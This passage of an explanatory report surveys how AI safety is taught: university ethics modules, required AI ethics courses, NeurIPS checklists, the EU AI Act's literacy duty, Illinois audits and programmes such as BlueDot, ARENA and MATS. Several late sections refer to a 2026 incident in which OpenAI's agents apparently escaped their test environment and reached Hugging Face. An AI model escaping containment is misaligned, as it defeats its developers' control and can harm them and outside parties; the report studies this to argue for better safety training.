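The guidelines are also voluntary. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying them in full. Some lecturers at liberal arts colleges argue that no model curriculum can suit every department, and prefer a procedure for adapting the guidelines to each college's aims. A lecturer who wants more time for ethics can cite them, but colleagues can ignore them without consequence.

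### Ethics lessons inside computing courses

Universities have been more willing to add ethics to existing computing courses. At Harvard, philosophers prepare short sessions for computer science classes, each on a problem that arises from the course's technical content. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that in every pilot course, more than 80 per cent of the students surveyed found the sessions interesting, and in all but two courses, more than 80 per cent wanted to learn more about ethics in later courses. Lecturers described their burden as modest.

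Northeastern adds sessions to its computing courses in which students analyse the values at stake in a technology. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023) found that these sessions improved students' moral attitudes, but warned that the approach had become popular faster than evidence for it had accumulated.

The University of Toronto has adopted ethics modules at the largest scale, placing them in computer science courses across all four undergraduate years. It lists AI safety among the public concerns behind them. The university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* reports that total enrolment in these courses passed 8,000 in one year, though a student who took three of the courses would count three times. Diane Horton, who leads the assessment, told the university that students who had met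 modules in only one or two courses were better able to identify ethical issues at work. Her team's papers, listed in the university's *Publications and Presentations*, suggest that students may not need many modules for the gains in attitude and confidence to last, though the team called for more research.

All three universities evaluated their own programmes, and most of the results concern students' interest, attitudes or confidence. The Bonn students left passwords unprotected until they were asked to protect them, which suggests that good intentions may not change what people build. The evaluations are better evidence about adoption. They show that computing lecturers will give up class time for a subject outside their expertise, as long as someone else prepares the lesson.

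### How many universities require it?

Nobody seems to have counted the universities that require AI safety, but Muzny and colleagues counted required courses in AI ethics. In April 2026 they examined 569 American universities, which produce 86 per cent of the country's computer science graduates, and found that 249 offered some kind of AI programme. They counted 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January and more than twice the number Wang cited in February.

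Of the 66 majors with analysable requirements, 25 (38 per cent) required a course in responsible or ethical AI, as did 24 per cent of 87 minors. Many of these courses may cover little about safety, but the count also leaves out ethics teaching inside other courses, such as Toronto's modules.

The 38 per cent is higher than the 21 per cent of chemical engineering departments that required process safety in 2006, and universities reached it before ABET had any criteria for AI degrees. New degrees may make this easier, because a department designing one does not have to remove an existing course to make room for ethics. Minors have less room, which may be why fewer of them include ethics.

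Very few students still graduate with AI majors. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found only 104 students earned bachelor's degrees in AI in 2023, from 19 universities. That was about one in a thousand of that year's American computing graduates, though the number will have grown since.

### An elective, a degree or a module?

An elective is the easiest of these to start, because one willing lecturer can do it. It reaches only students who choose it, and they probably already worry about safety. It mostly takes the lecturer's time. University of Maryland's *15 Proposals for AI-Focused Courses Awarded New Grants* reports $230,000 for fifteen new courses on AI in subjects from architecture to English, which suggests a rough development cost of $15,000 each.

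Electives can disappear when the lecturer leaves. Princeton gave its AI safety course a number that it uses for changing special topics, so nobody has to teach it again. Student-run groups need almost no staff time, but they can end when their organisers graduate. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group with weekly meetings and no work between them. That makes it easy to join, but students do much less work than in a course with marked assignments.

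At the other extreme, the University of Florida is developing a two-year master's degree in AI safety, made up of three certificates of three courses each and a final project with a company. The certificates cover the ethics of new technologies, the technical and philosophical foundations of safety, and governance. Someone has to teach all nine courses, and Muzny and colleagues say that a new AI degree can take one or two years to get university approval. But once a university has admitted students to a degree, it can't easily drop the subject when one professor leaves.

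A certificate can be much cheaper if the courses already exist. UT Austin's *Ethical AI portfolio program courses* requires graduate students to take four courses, with no more than two from any one department, from a list that includes robotics, information science and public policy. But the credential depends on departments continuing to offer those courses. Both universities will mostly teach people who want to specialise, which could leave ML with the same split as cybersecurity.

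A module inside a required ML course is the best way to reach people who will build models without specialising in safety. Among AI majors, 77 per cent require an ML course, twice the share that require ethics. Computer science students often take ML by choice, and those who skip it are less likely to build models later. The lecturer gives up only a class or two, but somebody has to write and update the lesson. Harvard and Toronto have people to do that work, while a smaller university would need a shared source of lessons like SAChE.

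A module is also easy to drop. A new lecturer who is short of time could replace it with more ML, and few people outside the course would notice. The department at Minnesota Duluth reduced this risk by agreeing on safety outcomes and reporting on them every year. An ML department could vote to write similar outcomes into its syllabuses, whether or not it wanted ABET's approval.

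## What can reach practitioners outside universities?

A safety module in a university ML course does not reach a self-taught programmer, or a physicist who went straight from a doctorate to an AI company. Conferences, lawmakers, employers and independent course providers can reach such people regardless of their degrees. The consequences of ignoring them vary considerably.

### Impact statements at an ML conference

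In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest ML conferences, told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. The program chairs, researchers who organise a single year's conference, set such rules. A paper that breaks them can be rejected, and doctoral students and academics need papers to get jobs.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements were "Not applicable", which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. About 10 per cent of all papers, and 25 per cent of theory papers, opted out in this or a similar way. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis,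 which covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Some discussed only benefits, and others only the effects on their own technical field. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times across the statements, "safety" 202 times and "surveillance" 79 times. Police forces and shops use computer vision to watch people, but the statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language papers, even excluding GPT-3.

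Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which almost half the authors finished their statement in under an hour, and the great majority in under two. They put much of the blame on incentives, because the conference required a statement but set no standard for its quality, and authors gained nothing by writing a careful one.

### The checklist that replaced them

The 2021 chairs dropped the compulsory section. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these issues. The new checklist covered topics such as limitations and reproducibility, and asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Answering "no" was not grounds for rejection, and the chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward honesty about harms. Unlike the 2020 sections, any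 discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit, so the chairs added a ninth page, which authors could use for anything.

NeurIPS still uses a checklist, which authors must complete under its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), but it requires no separate section on broader impacts. Papers that omit the checklist are rejected without review. In the checklist's question on broader impacts, authors now state whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and they should explain an answer of "no" or "not applicable".

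The explanations can be thin. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" and candidly adds that it mentions a benefit and no harms. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) concerns models that predict the time until an event such as a death. Its justification describes the paper as a deep benchmark analysis and doesn't mention anyone the work might help or hurt.

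NeurIPS has a stronger sanction for breaches of its Code of Ethics, which asks researchers to consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill people. The organisers can withdraw a published paper that breaks the code. But that sanction is meant for misconduct, so an author who gives a lazy answer on the checklist has little to fear from it.

### Do the questions change research?

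The best recent evidence comes from EMNLP, a language-processing conference that uses a similar checklist and published the answers for its 2025 papers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 checklists and found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the compulsory question about potential risks. About one in six of those who had to justify a "no" to that question left the space blank. Authors complied far more often with questions about how they ran their experiments.

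Across all questions, Jinnath and Zhao judged 45 per cent of the justifications for "no" inadequate because they had ten words or fewer. This measure is crude, since ten words are sometimes enough. A "yes" did not prove much either, since some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. One checklist referred reviewers more than 40 times to fewer than five sections, so anyone checking it would have had to keep rereading the same pages.

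Reviewers can also flag a paper for an ethical problem. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examined what happened when researchers resubmitted flagged papers, using full review histories for 25 cases and interviews with authors. The authors often revised their papers but rarely gave the flags as a reason for changing the research itself. This is probably partly because researchers have usually finished the work by the time reviewers see the paper.

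Another problem is that authors can now ask a language model to fill in the checklist, and researchers have built a tool to help draft the answers. An author who lets a model write the answers may never think about the questions. NeurIPS also tried using a model as a checker in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that the model received 234 papers and recommended improving between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every one. A checker that finds so many faults in every paper is hard to use as a measure of quality.

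Still, the rule reaches many people. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes similar requirements introduced by several other large conferences. About 39 per cent of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry. But a company that dislikes the rules can keep its research private, and most people who add a chatbot to a website will never submit a paper.

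### The European duty to teach staff

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to address their staff's "AI literacy". It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and sell them or put them into service, and to deployers, which use the systems in their work. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause.

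Originally, companies had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and asking governments to encourage literacy instead. The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duty but weakened it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026.

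Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Companies must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A hospital that buys a model for ranking emergency patients should therefore teach its nurses about that model and those patients. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether the nurses knew enough, whereas the hospital can now answer that it offered a course.

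AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform, describes the change as pragmatic and supports keeping the duty. Nobody had defined "sufficient", so a small company could not easily tell whether it was complying. Under the new text, the Commission must publish practical examples, and the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, is asked to recommend common objectives. If the objectives are good, companies may treat them as a syllabus, and the Board could revise them without waiting for new legislation.

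For safety education, the larger weakness is the scope of the Article 4 duty. It concerns people who operate and use AI systems, such as the hospital's nurses, more than the engineers who build them. The Act leaves out research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a team is outside it while training a new model or testing whether an unreleased one can hack. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems, which excludes many hobbyists.

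Companies also risk little by doing the minimum. The Act as adopted in 2024 set maximum fines for breaking many of its articles but not Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law. There seems to be no study of whether the duty has changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

American chemical law imposes a stricter duty. The federal process safety rule of 1992 requires employers to train everyone who operates a covered process, repeat the training at least every three years, and record how they checked that each worker understood it. Every team that analyses a plant's hazards must include somebody who knows the method it is using. The rule does not require a degree, but it gives a company a reason to hire or train at least one person who can do hazard analysis.

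### Audits and the demand for trained people

American states have started to regulate frontier developers directly. The Illinois governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main requirements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are that developers publish a framework for managing the risks of their models, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent third-party audits, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits start in January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini.

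Training staff is not among these main duties. The auditor checks whether the developer is meeting the law's requirements for its framework. If the framework promises that everyone who tests for dangerous capabilities will first take a course, the auditor can ask for the records. If it never mentions training, there may be nothing to check. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a move from making companies describe their safety processes to making them prove that the processes work. That move would help safety teaching only at developers whose processes already included it.

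California lawmakers have also considered a public register of AI auditors. The bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and disclose information about themselves. Such a register is useful because it makes auditors easier to find and complain about. But the bill as introduced in 2025 did not require auditors to take any particular course, so the register would not work like a medical licence.

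So these laws mostly create demand for people who already have the skills, and the demand will be small at first. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If twenty companies each needed ten auditors, that would create 200 jobs, too few to persuade many universities to change a syllabus. The developers would also need staff to prepare for the audits, who would work closer to the models than the auditors.

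The Illinois law may do more for staff who can already spot hazards, because it creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Even a well-trained engineer will often keep quiet about a danger if she expects to lose her job for mentioning it.

### What employers teach their own staff

Employers can require safety training for all their staff, whatever their education. No public document seems to set out what a frontier developer requires all its technical staff to learn about safety. These companies publish long reports on how they test models, but very little about how they train their staff.

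Larger technology companies have general courses. Microsoft reported in 2024 that nearly all its employees had completed a compulsory course on business conduct that covered responsible AI. Such courses reach everybody for an hour or so, but an accountant and a researcher who designs training rewards need to know different things. Like research ethics certificates, completion rates show only that people attended.

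The incidents of 2026 do not seem to have changed this, at least in public. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack had no separate part on training staff. The company may well have briefed its engineers privately, but outsiders cannot tell, and lecturers and smaller companies cannot use any material from those briefings.

The 1992 rule requires chemical companies to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, and to start within 48 hours. They must then review the report with every worker whose job it concerns, including contractors. A similar rule at OpenAI might have brought the early signs of the attack to the leaders who did not understand them in July, but only if someone had first classed those signs as an incident.

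Chemical companies also bear the losses from many of their own accidents. An explosion can kill employees, destroy expensive equipment and stop production for months, which helps explain why Chevron and Dow paid for teaching materials. The incentive is imperfect because companies don't bear all the harm. Most of the people killed at Bhopal lived near the plant and had no stake in it. Even a strong incentive doesn't give people the knowledge they need to prevent accidents. The T2 explosion killed one of the company's owners, a chemical engineer who had strong reasons to prevent it.

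Who is harmed by an ML failure depends on the hazard. If a lending model wrongly rejects people, the applicants suffer most of the harm. A model that escapes its test environment is more like a chemical reactor, because it can damage its maker, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. Frontier developers therefore have a growing interest in teaching staff about loss of control, and a much weaker one in teaching them about bias. Companies' own courses will probably also emphasize loss of control over bias unless customers or regulators ask for more.

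### BlueDot, ARENA and MATS

Some practitioners teach themselves with help. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups that a few people in Cambridge started in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and could find no courses. It says it has trained more than 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, and that hundreds of them work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It offers a free 90-minute introductory course, as well as in-person programmes and grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who have decided to change career.

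These numbers are weak evidence of the courses' effects. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* counts people at major AI companies among the graduates of its AI safety courses, but some may have had those jobs before they enrolled. BlueDot also says it aims to attract the most motivated and thoughtful people, who might have entered the field anyway. Seven thousand is small compared with the number of people who graduate in computing each year, though the hundreds in and around frontier developers may matter more if the risk is concentrated there.

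ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches engineering skills for safety research. It brings about 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks of programming exercises on how language models work internally, reinforcement learning and model testing. Applicants must already program well. The organisers publish the exercises free, so a lecturer could use them in a course, or a programmer could work through them alone, without teaching staff or other students.

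MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, is closer to an apprenticeship. Scholars spend about three months on a research project under an experienced mentor, usually with a stipend. The programme awards no degree and accepts only a small share of applicants. In a 2024 survey, nearly four-fifths of the former scholars who replied said they were working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That figure may overstate the programme's effect, because mentors had picked promising people who wanted such careers, and those who had since left the field had less reason to reply.

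Because the organisers rank applicants for a limited number of places, they could run a fair test by comparing those who just got in with those who narrowly missed. If both groups ended up in similar jobs, the programme would mostly be selecting talent rather than creating it. It might still be worth running, because employers who trust the selection can hire faster.

### A certificate for governance staff

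The International Association of Privacy Professionals launched its AI Governance Professional certificate in 2024, mainly for people in law, privacy, compliance and risk management. Anyone can sit the exam for several hundred dollars, with no degree or experience required. It has 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as AI laws, risk frameworks and how organisations should oversee the systems they build or buy. Holders must complete continuing education to stay certified.

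This exam may help candidates get or keep a job, so it reaches people with no special interest in AI safety, who have less reason to apply for MATS. But a candidate can pass without testing a model, and a compliance officer who knows the rules will still depend on engineers to notice when a test result is misleading. The Illinois audits may increase demand for such certificates. Whether the auditors also need the skills ARENA teaches will depend on how closely the state expects them to examine the models.

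Voluntary courses may have an advantage, since the evidence on research ethics suggested that people learn more readily when they choose to attend. But the people who sign up for eight weeks of reading about loss of control are rarely the ones who most need persuading that a model's average accuracy is not enough. An ML engineer at a bank who thinks safety is somebody else's job can ignore BlueDot's courses for an entire career without consequence.

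### Reach and speed

| Mechanism | Whom it reaches | What ignoring it costs | How quickly its content can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Researchers who submit papers | Rejection if the checklist is missing, little if the answers are poor | Each year |
| Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI at companies in the EU market | Depends on national law | Examples and recommendations can change quickly, but the duty took two years to amend |
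| Employer training | Anyone the company employs | Possibly the job | Within days |
| Independent courses | People who apply | Nothing, unless an employer wants the certificate | Between one intake and the next |

All four can move faster than accreditation, which will have taken three years to produce the first criteria for AI degrees. Speed helps them keep up with changing hazards, but it also makes content easy to remove. NeurIPS introduced its impact statements and abolished them within about a year. A chemical engineering department can count on the hazards clause still being there when it plans next year's courses, but a company that built its training around the impact statement would have had to start again.

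The Hugging Face attack shows what each could do. An employer could have taught from the detailed accounts the week they came out, and BlueDot could have added them for its next group of students. NeurIPS could add a question about escaped agents to its next checklist, which would mainly affect researchers who work on agents. Under Article 4, a company could leave the attack out of its training and still say it was supporting its staff's AI literacy.

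All four miss some practitioners. A developer at a small American firm who builds a booking assistant for local clinics publishes no papers, has no European customers and has never heard of MATS. Whether she learns about hazards depends on her employer, who may know less about them than she does. The clinics could make the firm care by asking, before they sign a contract, who has analysed what happens if the assistant gives a patient with chest pain an appointment several days away.
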